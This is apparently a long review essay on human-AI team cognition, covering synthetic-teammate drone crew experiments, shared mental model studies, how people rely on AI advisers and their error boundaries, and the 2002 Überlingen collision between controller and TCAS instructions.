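Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and colleagues developed the theory of interactive team cognition from years of experiments with this task. In *Team Cognition as Interaction*, Cooke contrasts it with the traditional view that a team's thinking lies in what its members know and how that knowledge is distributed. On the interactive view, team cognition is something members do together, so researchers should measure it by observing the whole team rather than by testing members and combining their scores.

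This would explain how a crew can coordinate well even though its members know different things. But a crew might have all the knowledge it needs, sensibly divided among its members, and still miss the target because a message came too late.

Cooke and colleagues had some evidence for this from 20 all-human crews. After the first and last of five missions, crew members rated pairs of terms such as altitude and zoom, and the researchers compared the Pathfinder networks built from those ratings. Neither the similarity nor the accuracy of the networks changed reliably. Over the same missions, observers' average rating of how well the crews worked together rose from 1.7 to 3.1 out of 5, and the crews' performance also improved.

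This is weaker evidence against shared knowledge than it seems. The crews had an hour and a half of training and one mission before the first ratings, so members may have already learned most of what they needed. With only 20 crews, the study could also have missed a modest change. The ratings also covered only the task model. The researchers tested members' knowledge of teamwork too, but didn't report the results because of problems collecting the data. One would expect the learning to show in the team model, which includes knowing that the pilot needs the height limit before reaching the target.

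*Knowledge Training Versus Process Training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory more directly by training crews in three ways. Some crews learned about one another's roles, some practised a fixed procedure for coordinating, and others practised dealing with disruptions that forced them to coordinate in different ways. The crews trained with disruptions performed better under a high workload. Those that practised the fixed procedure did worse in one of the missions after a break. Practice at adapting seems to have been more useful than lessons about roles, although the disruptions may also have taught members what their teammates needed.

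### The reply from research on shared mental models

Researchers who study shared mental models can accept much of this. Like DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, van Rensburg and colleagues hold that a team's shared knowledge and its interactions influence each other. The crews' conversations could therefore have built knowledge that made later conversations more effective.

The interactive theory also has trouble explaining silent coordination, which Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues describe as the observation that started research on team cognition. Its defenders can count a well-timed turn as interaction even if nobody speaks. But members must retain something from earlier missions to time the turn, and it seems reasonable to call that knowledge.

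Some of what members know probably has to match. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) argues that teammates need a consistent picture of the information relevant to their common goals, even if the rest of their knowledge differs. It cites several studies in which shared situation awareness predicted team performance, including one that Cooke co-wrote in 2001. It also concedes that shared mental models are hard to measure objectively, which is one reason for measuring interaction.

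A well-timed message may itself be evidence of a good team model. A photographer who gives the pilot a height limit before the pilot asks is anticipating what the pilot will need. The two schools may therefore disagree about what to measure and train more than about what good crews do.

### A program in the pilot's seat

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought processes such as memory and learning. The program had about 2,400 rules for what to do in different circumstances and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It read and wrote messages, kept track of the situation and flew the drone. In 120 trial runs with simple software partners, its pilot score was 889 out of a possible 1,000, higher than human pilots typically scored.

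Cooke and colleagues then compared three kinds of crew, with 10 crews of each kind. The navigator and photographer were always ordinary participants. The pilot was the program, another ordinary participant, or a researcher who knew the task well and followed a script for asking teammates for information and giving it to them at the right time. Each crew flew five missions.

| | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
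|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The mission score starts at 1,000 and falls when a crew misses targets, spends time in an alarm or warning state, or takes good photographs too slowly. Crews with the program averaged 44 points more than novice crews, but the difference could be due to chance. With 10 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate real difference. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, conclude that a program could become a full teammate but that its effect on the team's coordination needs to improve.

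Matching the novices was also a fairly low standard. The novice crews' mission scores didn't improve reliably over the five missions, while the expert's crews improved over the first four. The program's crews scored lower on the last mission than on the first.

The efficiency score reflects delays at each target that the mission score does not show. Like the mission score, it starts at 1,000. A crew loses a point for each second it spends in the zone around a target and 200 points for a bad or missing photograph. Crews lost an average of 61 points per target with the expert, 134 with a novice and 180 with the program. A crew can take a respectable number of photographs in 40 minutes and still waste time at each target because someone is waiting for a message.

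The program's own score fell from 889 with software partners to 608 with people, so being good at the task did not make it a good pilot for a human crew. Some of the drop had little to do with teamwork. In four missions, the program stopped interacting with its teammates even when they sent clear and timely messages, and the researchers had to estimate the missing mission scores statistically. The program's scores also varied three times as much as the novices', so a few very bad missions may have lowered its average.

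### Pushing and pulling information

Crew members push information when they pass it on before anyone asks, and pull it when they ask for it. Pushing saves time, and the recipient doesn't have to notice that something is missing. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), human teams whose members volunteer information generally perform better, and high-performing teams get what they need with fewer questions.

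Cooke and colleagues counted both kinds of message in their three kinds of crew:

| Average count | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates about one's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

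The researchers conclude that crews with the program pulled more information than they pushed. The counts only partly support this. These crews pushed the least and had to repeat requests most often, but they also asked the fewest questions about one another's status, even in the last mission. In the all-human crews, the number of questions fell with practice, as one would expect if members were learning to anticipate one another. In crews with the program, the number stayed about the same.

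The crews with the expert asked the most questions and still performed best, so asking for information is not a fault in itself. The expert's script included questions timed to get teammates to share the right information before each target. A pilot who asks for the height limit two minutes early helps almost as much as a navigator who volunteers it.

The program could state its own needs but was poor at working out when its teammates needed something. It also couldn't cope with all the ways people might phrase a message, so the researchers gave the navigator and photographer a template. The template may have made the problem worse, because people who have to fit every message into a set form may send fewer optional ones, even if they know a teammate would find them useful.

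People may also behave differently because they think they are working with a machine. Researchers tested this with the 20 all-human crews whose knowledge ratings hardly changed. Each crew had a human pilot in another room, but the researchers told half the crews that the pilot was a computer. Those crews made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews, and nearly all came from the navigator and photographer. The difference was not statistically reliable, but Cooke and colleagues read it as a sign that people want more control over a machine. Teammates who believed the pilot was a computer also liked the pilot more. The two groups' mission scores were almost the same.

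The deception was imperfect, since 90% of the teammates concerned later said they had suspected that the pilot was human. However, they were asked directly whether they had suspected this, which may have suggested the idea to some of them.

### Rigid, unstable and flexible crews

Researchers also analysed the crews' coordination dynamics, or how their patterns of communication repeat and change over time, because message counts don't show whether a crew has settled into a pattern. They divided each mission into minutes and recorded who sent a message in each. They then looked for minutes that resembled earlier ones and calculated determinism, the share of these repeats that belonged to a longer repeated sequence.

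For example, let A mean a minute in which only the navigator writes, B one in which only the pilot writes, and C one in which only the photographer writes. If six minutes go A, B, C, A, B, C, the second half repeats the first, and determinism is 100%. If they go A, B, C, B, A, C, each member still writes twice, but no two-minute sequence repeats, and determinism is 0%.

*Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) applied methods of this kind to crews whose pilot was the program, a novice or an expert. Crews with the program were rigid, and crews with a novice were unstable. Crews with the expert were in between. The paper calls them "metastable" because they had regular patterns but could leave them when something unexpected happened. Performance and situation awareness were best at this moderate level of stability. In three example crews, determinism was 52% with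 the program, 47% with the expert and 34% with a novice.

A moderately stable pattern makes sense for this task. Crews need a routine because every target requires the same three steps, but they have to break it when a new target appears halfway through a mission. The 2007 experiment with fixed-procedure training also suggests this.

It is less clear that stability itself made the difference. The expert knew the task, asked good questions and produced moderately stable communication, and any of these could have raised the crew's score. Determinism also does not measure the content of messages. In the illustrative crew with the program, much of the repetition came from minutes when nobody wrote anything, so its apparent rigidity may partly reflect silence. The medium also affects stability. In an earlier comparison by Cooke and colleagues, all-human crews that typed coordinated more stably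 than crews that spoke, with no reliable difference in performance.

Later papers have sometimes overstated the finding. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* says that rigid communication with an artificial teammate led to worse performance when crews met unexpected obstacles. In the 2016 report, crews with the program did overcome fewer obstacles than novice crews, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The expert's crews did clearly better than both, with odds of overcoming an obstacle about seven times those of crews with the program and four times those of novice crews.

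### When the equipment or the pilot fails

In later experiments, a researcher secretly played the part of the program, which let the experimenters decide exactly when and how the pilot would fail. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes one experiment in which they told the other two crew members that the pilot was a synthetic agent with a limited ability to communicate. Crews flew ten missions in two sessions, a week or two apart, and faced three kinds of trouble. In an automation failure, a display gave the pilot or photographer wrong information, such as the wrong distance to the target. In an autonomy failure, the pilot itself malfunctioned. The last mission also included a simulated cyberattack.

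As crews gained experience, they overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and they did poorly against the attack. Yet their overall performance improved over the missions, and members sent more information without being asked and requested less. Better routine coordination evidently did not prepare them for a faulty teammate.

One possible reason is that people can check a wrong display against what another member sees, but to recognise a faulty pilot they need to know how it normally behaves. A crew used to a terse and sometimes unhelpful pilot might mistake a real malfunction for its usual behaviour. The experiment did not test what people expected of the pilot, so it can't confirm this explanation.

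Two crews reacted differently to trouble in the last mission. In one, all three members communicated more during each kind of trouble, and the crew overcame all of it. In the other, the crew communicated more during the automation failure and dealt with it, but the navigator sent no messages while the pilot was malfunctioning. That crew overcame neither the pilot's malfunction nor the attack.

### Did the crews act together without shared understanding?

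The experiments show that a crew can perform as well as human novices even if its machine pilot has only a limited model of its teammates. This fits a wider pattern. In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) observe that researchers have mostly designed artificial teammates to do their own tasks independently, so the teams work more like a sum of separate parts. In the drone task, this independence was enough to get most of the photographs, but not to work efficiently at each target.

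The experiments don't show that these crews acted together without understanding one another. The navigator and photographer had instructions on how to talk to the program, so they may have had quite an accurate model of it. The understanding could have been one-sided, with people adapting to a machine that did little to adapt to them. Cooke and colleagues measured knowledge in the experiment with the program, but their report leaves out the results. Without a comparison between what the program represented and what its teammates knew, nobody can say how similar their models were or whether crews with more similar models did better.

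The experiments also did not test partners with different priorities. Every crew worked to the same scoring rules, which fixed in advance how much a photograph was worth compared with avoiding an alarm. Crew members were all supposed to have the same priorities, and their problems were with passing information and timing. These problems resemble the case of the pilot and wingman who both put survival first but turned opposite ways. To test whether partners with different priorities can coordinate, researchers would have to give the program a different scoring rule from its teammates.

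### From ACT-R to language models

The program in these experiments predates modern language models, but the results still shape how researchers describe human-AI teams. The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, for instance, attributes poor coordination in such teams to artificial members that fail to anticipate and adapt. A language model might have the same weakness, but it would not need the message templates, and those templates may explain some of what the Mesa researchers saw.

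Reviews of newer work still find that adding an AI teammate does not automatically help. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, AI can improve performance when it gives well-timed advice about teamwork itself, such as how to divide resources. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants from 2007 to 2024 and found much less research on how such teams form and improve over the long term than on how they divide work and coordinate.

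The experiments with language models from 2025 and 2026 described earlier test some of the abilities a drone pilot would need. To volunteer information in time, a pilot has to predict what its teammates are about to do, and GPT-5.5 often failed to make such predictions in the Map Task. Sharing everything is not a solution either, since communicating freely made Lu and colleagues' simulated software agents less efficient.

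With a language model as the pilot, researchers could also collect the evidence that the ACT-R experiments lack. They could pause a mission, ask all three crew members what each of the others needs next, and compare the answers with the messages they then send. This would distinguish a pilot that fails to identify the photographer's need for a height limit from one that identifies it but doesn't pass the limit on.

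## Do people and AI decide better when each has an accurate model of the other?

The drone experiments did not compare the synthetic pilot's model with its teammates' models. Other researchers have varied these models by telling people different things about an AI system and giving the system different information about people. In one such experiment, people scored best when they understood both the task and the AI. In a later experiment with two AI advisers that contradicted each other, however, people who understood the advisers worked faster but made worse decisions on average.

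Researchers who review the literature often blame human-AI teams' poor results on a lack of mutual understanding. For example, *AI-teaming*, by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, gives it as a reason these teams frequently underperform. But less skilled people or a worse AI could cause both the poor understanding and the poor results. To test whether understanding affects results, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

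### Planting errors on both sides

Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, had 117 people plan disaster relief with an AI adviser. In each of 12 tasks, the person placed a resource on a city map of 100 squares. Four coloured overlays showed population, power cuts, the storm and flooding. Green was worth 10 points, yellow 5, orange 1 and black 0, and a square's value was its total across the overlays. The AI drew a box around nine squares that, by its calculation, included the best one. The person could place the resource inside or outside the box, and then saw a score from 0 to 100%.

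Two other colours allowed Walsh to plant errors. Purple squares were evacuated areas and cost 25 points. Red squares had a high value, but they were hazardous and the person could not use them. There were three possible errors:

- The person misunderstood the task. Walsh told some people that purple squares were densely populated and worth 50 points.
- The person misunderstood the AI. Some people with the wrong value for purple heard that the AI had the same scoring information as they did and was always accurate. Others with the same wrong value heard that the AI was sometimes wrong and valued purple squares differently, but not whose value was right.
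- The AI misunderstood the person. One version of the AI treated red squares as available. In half the tasks a red square had the highest value, so this version recommended the area around a square that the person could not use.

A quiz after the instructions checked that people had the intended beliefs. Walsh combined the errors into five groups:

| Group | Person's task model | Person's model of the AI | AI's model of the person |
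|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Right | Right | Right |
| Two-way | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Person only | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| AI only | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In every group, the person and the AI shared the goal of helping as many people as possible. They could still favour different squares, because one might count an evacuated area as a gain of 50 points and the other as a loss of 25.

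Walsh estimated the effect of each side's model with a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, add the results for time and for effort, which they measured by how often people clicked on the information sources:

| Error | Score | Time per task | Clicks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
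| Person misunderstands the task | −12.8 points | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Person misunderstands the task and the AI | −22.2 points | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| AI misunderstands the person | −5.3 points (not reliable) | +8.3 seconds | +5.2 |

The person's understanding mainly affected the quality of the decision, and the AI's understanding mainly affected how much work the decision took. When the AI recommended an area around a forbidden square, people had to search the map themselves, but they often still found a good square. People whose AI had information about the red squares also reported less effort and mental demand.

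The AI's model of the person may have improved scores too. The estimated gain was 5.3 points (standard error 3.8), with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 13, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a useful improvement.

### Can knowing the AI make up for misunderstanding the task?

An accurate model of the AI can partly make up for misunderstanding the task. People who misunderstood only the task scored 12.8 points below those with complete models, while people who also misunderstood the AI scored 22.2 points below. Understanding the AI removed about two-fifths of the loss. It helped more as people gained experience, and by the end of the 12 tasks, those who had misunderstood only the task had made up much of the difference.

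Feedback probably made this possible. A person who chose a purple square saw a score of 0%. Someone who already knew that the AI valued purple squares differently had a likely explanation for the score, while someone who thought the AI used the same values did not.

But the information about the AI also contained a clue about the task. A person who hears that an adviser values purple squares differently has a reason to doubt their own valuation. They might have gained much less from a description of the AI that didn't mention purple squares, such as its accuracy rate.

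The descriptions were not entirely accurate either. The version of the AI that had information about red squares used the correct value for every colour, so its box should always have contained the best available square. People in the "AI only" group were therefore right to think it was always accurate, but wrong to think it scored purple squares as they did. People in the "two-way" group heard that it was sometimes wrong, although its advice was sound.

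People in the "person only" group compensated for an AI that didn't know about the red squares, but they took significantly longer and clicked much more than the "two-way" group. People in the "AI only" group put in the least effort, but they scored worse than the "two-way" group and their scores varied more. One possible reason is that some of them accepted the AI's box without much checking, which worked well, while others went straight for the purple square.

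The experiment included no participants who understood the task but misunderstood the AI, so its results can't show how much an expert would gain from knowing more about an AI adviser. An expert makes fewer errors for the AI to expose, but may also be quicker to dismiss good advice that looks odd.

### Matching advice to the way a person decides

An AI can also model how a person makes decisions. In earlier experiments with a similar map, Walsh worked out people's strategies from the information they looked at and the squares they chose. Some people used only two or three sources of information, and others used four or more. A program could use clicks and viewing times to classify people into these two broad types correctly in 92% of cases for one city and 81% for another.

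Walsh then tested whether people did better with advice that suited their strategy. The full task had six sources of information on each of 100 squares, or 600 values to consider. Two kinds of advice each cut this to 300 values. One reduced the six sources to three, which should suit people who use few sources. The other reduced the 100 squares to 50, which should suit people who compare options thoroughly.

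Both kinds of help improved accuracy, but Walsh did not find enough evidence that matching the help to the person made a difference. People decided fastest when the number of sources was cut, whatever strategy they had used before. An AI can evidently have a fairly good model of a person that is of little use for the decision. Knowing that the person couldn't use a red square saved time because it changed which squares were worth recommending.

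### When two AI advisers disagree

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh put a person in charge of two AI agents. The 80 participants had to choose where to put food and a generator on a 64-square map of a storm-hit city. One agent suggested a location for the food, and the other suggested one for the generator. Each agent also combined the maps of flooding and no-go areas into one summary map for the person.

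Narayanan and Feigh varied whether the agents were compatible. Compatible agents processed the two maps in the same way, so their summaries were identical, but in 6 of the 12 tasks both were wrong. Incompatible agents produced conflicting summaries and were wrong at different times, again in 6 tasks, so the person always had a correct summary but had to work out which one it was. Half the participants in each condition received a team model, which explained the inconsistency between the agents and how it affected the summaries.

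When the agents were compatible, the explanation had no detectable effect on people's scores. When the agents were incompatible, people without the explanation scored higher on average, and the difference was statistically significant. They also took longer and looked at more information. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflicting maps made these people more vigilant, while those with the explanation had an "illusion of understanding" and checked less.

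The paper's abstract gives more weight to a benefit over time, but the results don't show that people learned faster with the explanation. With incompatible agents, people improved by 1.03 points per task with the explanation and by 0.57 without it, and only the first improvement was statistically significant. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference of 0.46 has a standard error of about √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57, and could easily have arisen by chance.

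The explanation also made people more willing to accept the agents' suggestions, but no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Acceptance rose while appropriate responses stayed the same, so people must have accepted about as many extra bad suggestions as good ones. An example with invented percentages shows why. Each agent was right half the time. Suppose people without the explanation accept 60% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones. They respond appropriately 60% of the time, because they also reject 60% of the wrong ones. If the explanation raises both acceptance rates by 10 points, to 70% and 50%, people still respond appropriately 60% of the time.

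People who had the explanation did decide faster, and they reported less effort and mental demand when working with incompatible agents. That could be a good trade-off in a routine job with many small decisions, but in disaster relief, as Narayanan and Feigh point out, a small improvement in a decision may save lives.

Agreement between agents can be misleading. When the compatible agents' summaries were wrong, they were wrong in the same way, so the screen showed no sign of a problem. With the incompatible agents, people could at least see that one agent had made a mistake.

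### Teams with more people or more agents

Most advice experiments involve only one person. *Let's Think Together!* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2022) compared teams of three people, two people with one agent, and one person with two agents in an emergency management simulation. Members' team models were less consistently similar in the teams with agents than in the all-human teams. People also felt they shared less understanding with agents than with other people, and they trusted agents less when they had no human teammate.

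Teams can perform well despite lower trust and less consistent models. In *I See You*, which used the same simulation, teams with agents outperformed all-human teams, and teams with more than one agent did best. Teams with agents also tended to have more similar team models when members had good spatial awareness. All-human teams showed the opposite pattern, but follow-up tests of this difference were inconclusive.

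Neither study can show that similar models caused better performance, because both studies changed who was on the team and then measured the models and the results. An agent that is good at the simulation will raise the team's score whether or not anyone understands it.

Adding an AI can also affect how well the people on a team understand one another. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on this. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed it to suggest either warm, sympathetic replies or formal ones. Each participant then talked about the work with a human interviewer who didn't know which version the participant had used.

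People who discuss customer complaints will use some of the same words as a chatbot that has just helped with them. To account for this, the researchers counted how many of each person's spoken words had appeared in their own chat and how many had appeared in a chat from the other group. The average was 3.00 words per utterance for a person's own chat and 2.79 for the other. The difference is reliable but small, at about one extra word in every five utterances.

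In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a logic puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master" played recorded messages at fixed times, giving either helpful hints or useless and misleading remarks in a human-sounding or robotic voice. Teams picked up some of the assistant's names for objects and talked more about whatever it had just mentioned, even though 77% of participants did not consider it part of the team.

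Afterwards, members answered six questions about how far the team agreed on strategy. When the messages were helpful, members reported similar agreement whichever voice they heard. When the messages were unhelpful, agreement was lower if the voice sounded human and higher if it sounded robotic. Teams that heard the unhelpful robotic voice also adopted the fewest of its terms for the main parts of the puzzle. They said "we" more often than teams that heard the unhelpful human voice. Riedl and colleagues suggest that members found it easier to treat the robotic voice as an outsider and unite against it.

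The result for shared mental models is weaker than the results for language. Each condition had only five teams, and the questionnaire measured perceived rather than actual agreement. The reported p-value of .041 also doesn't match the reported F of 5.5 with 3 and 65 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about .002. Every team also had an assistant, so the experiment compares kinds of assistant and can't show whether having one raises or lowers agreement.

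### Knowing when the AI is wrong

Perhaps the most useful thing a person can know about an AI adviser is when it makes mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They argued that a team's performance depends on the person's model of this boundary as well as on the AI's accuracy.

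Suppose an AI and a guard check 100 camera images for intruders. The AI is right about all 75 daytime images but only 5 of the 25 night images. The guard alone is right 70% of the time, by day or night. A guard who always accepts the AI's answer gets 80 images right. A guard who knows about the AI's problem with night images accepts its answer by day and ignores it at night, which gives 75 + (.70 × 25), or 92.5 correct answers on average. If the AI's 20 errors were scattered at random, the guard could do no better than accept every answer.

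In experiments with a simplified advice task, Bansal and colleagues found that people formed better models of an AI when its error boundary was simple and its errors were consistent. For example, "it fails at night" is easier to learn than either "it fails at night if it is raining and the camera faces east" or "it fails on about half of night images".

A companion study that year, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that making the AI more accurate can make the team worse. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%. It now gets all 25 night images right but makes 10 errors by day. The guard doesn't know this and keeps following the old rule. The team gets 65 daytime images right and an average of 17.5 at night, for a total of 82.5, which is 10 fewer than before the update.

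Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right. In the example, the new system is right about 70 of the 80 images the old one got right, so compatibility is 87.5%. Developers can train a system to avoid new errors in cases it used to get right, although this may make it somewhat less accurate overall. They can also tell people what has changed, which would let the guard trust the AI at night.

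These experiments are seven years old and used much simpler systems than today's language models, whose errors are often harder to describe in a short rule. But the problem still applies to any AI that changes while its users keep their old habits. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) compares different patterns of errors and notes that little earlier research had done so.

People also tend to simplify what they learn about an AI's accuracy. In another of Walsh's experiments, people judged how well an AI had met a list of conditions when it placed a resource. Their judgments were most accurate when it had met all or none of the conditions. Otherwise, they tended to overrate an AI that did fairly well and underrate one that did fairly badly. Someone who thinks of an AI as simply good or bad will have trouble learning that it performs well by day but poorly at night.

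People who know about a tool's weakness may still fail to account for it. Walsh describes a 1997 flight-planning study in which users tended to follow a tool's advice even when they knew it was ignoring the weather. Others abandoned the tool and made their own plans.

### When agreement hides a mistake

A person who accepts an AI's advice agrees with it about what to do, whether they understood why the advice was right or had no idea and took a chance.

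*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how experienced quiz players rely on AI. The 23 players formed nine teams and played 24 games, choosing AI teammates from 16 systems they knew only by nickname. Most of the systems used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%.

The games tested two kinds of reliance. The first part of each round tested delegation. Any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, but a team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and its chance to answer. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, but they had to decide without knowing what it would say next, so delegation depended on already having a good model of the AI.

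Muting the AI raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Together, these teams gained an estimated 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight, based on how they might have scored if they had muted at other times. But only 9% of their muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late. The other 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a twenty-question game. Some teams may have given up on a useful AI after one or two bad answers.

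In the second part, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Human players before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI teammate on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

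The teams' final answers were better than those of the humans alone or of a perfect judge who always picked the better AI. Gor and colleagues found that teams rarely relied on the AIs too much or too little. When a team had a correct answer and an AI offered a wrong one, the team switched to the wrong answer 1.7% of the time (over-reliance). When the team was wrong and an AI was right, it failed to adopt the AI's answer 3.9% of the time (under-reliance).

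The first figure may understate over-reliance, because it covers only cases where the players started with a correct answer. In about half of cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in it. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. In the other quarter or so, they adopted a wrong answer, which didn't count as over-reliance unless they had first given the right one. Adopting the AI's answer was often still sensible, since their own guess would probably have been worse.

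Agreement also made mistakes harder to correct. When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other gave a correct one, players failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, players gave up a correct answer more often, over 10% of the time. Players treated agreement as independent confirmation, but two language models may make the same mistake because they learned from similar text. The compatible agents in Narayanan and Feigh's experiment created the same problem by design.

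When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence score to choose between their answers worked about as well as tossing a coin. Different systems also used the confidence scale differently, so an answer one system rated at 90% might be less likely to be right than an answer another rated at 80%. Parakh, Bowers and Feigh note in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust* that this kind of openness sometimes leads people to rely on an AI too much and sometimes too little. They propose an experiment to test whether it matters that people recognise when an AI is aware of its own abilities.

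Players seemed to learn about their AI teammates. When the two AI answers differed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. A more accurate understanding of the AI teammates could explain this, but nobody tested what the players believed about each system. The topics also changed from round to round, and teams could choose different AI teammates, so some of the improvement may have come from easier choices.

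The study also suggests why people may accept an AI's reasoning without judging it well. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best signs that an AI's answer was correct, but players were more influenced by surface features, such as quotations or words repeated from the question. Players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when they saw explanations that cited specific clues. Since the researchers didn't assign explanations at random, the clues may not have caused the change. When a question is easy, it may be easier both for an AI to cite clues and for players to recognise the right answer.

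## Who decides when a pilot or commander and a machine disagree?

Pilots on a collision course have about half a minute to react, whereas quiz players and disaster planners had time to think about an AI system's answer before accepting it. Aviation authorities therefore decide in advance whose instructions a crew must follow if a person and a machine disagree. They made that rule much clearer after a 2002 collision between two aircraft that everyone involved was trying to keep apart.

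### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns a crew about nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend if a collision looks likely.

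Investigators at the BFU, the German air accident bureau, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and one surviving TCAS computer. This timeline follows the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | No instruction from the controller |
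| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; pilot starts down two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | Descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

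All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. "It says climb," said a copilot who sat behind the others and had no official role on the flight. "He is guiding us down," the captain replied, meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller also told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

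The controller didn't know about either TCAS order, because the units did not send them to the ground. He believed he had solved the problem and turned to a third aircraft. He was working alone with two screens and two radio frequencies while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone system and a visual collision warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone.

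### How two machines pick opposite directions

A TCAS unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The unit uses the replies to estimate the time until each aircraft is at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a warning about 48 seconds before that point and an order about 35 seconds before it. When the Tupolev's unit issued its order to climb, the Boeing was 7.11 nautical miles away and approaching at about 0.2 nautical miles a second, which left about 36 seconds.

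The two units then coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The Tupolev was about 50 feet higher, so it was told to climb, which kept the flight paths from crossing. If both units choose the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address switches, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The searcher and the drone lacked this kind of convention when they had to split up between the ridge and the river.

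The arrangement depends on both crews complying, because each unit chooses its direction to fit the other's. A crew that moves opposite to its unit's instruction makes the other crew's correct response dangerous. EUROCONTROL warns that this can leave the other aircraft less protected than if the disobedient crew's aircraft had carried no unit.

At Überlingen, the crews would have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or if both had followed TCAS. The table gives rough vertical distances for each combination. It assumes that a crew obeying TCAS starts to climb or descend after five seconds, at the standard 1,500 feet a minute. For the Tupolev's descent on the controller's instruction, it uses the roughly 1,100 feet that the aircraft actually lost.

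| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing follows the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | About 1,550 feet apart | About 775 feet apart |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | About 1,100 feet apart |

Only one combination ends in a collision. A rule that crews always follow the controller leads to the bottom right cell, and a rule that they always follow TCAS leads to the top left. The crews collided because one followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

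There are still good reasons to put TCAS ahead of the controller. It issues an order only when normal separation has already failed, so by then the controller has probably missed something. A controller also has to speak to one crew at a time, whereas the TCAS units on the two aircraft tell both crews to move at the same moment.

### Why the crews followed different rules

Both crews could have defended their choice from their own manuals. The Boeing's operator told pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The Tupolev's manual also prohibited this, but another passage described looking out of the window and obeying air traffic control as the most important ways to avoid a collision. It listed TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, and international rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority".

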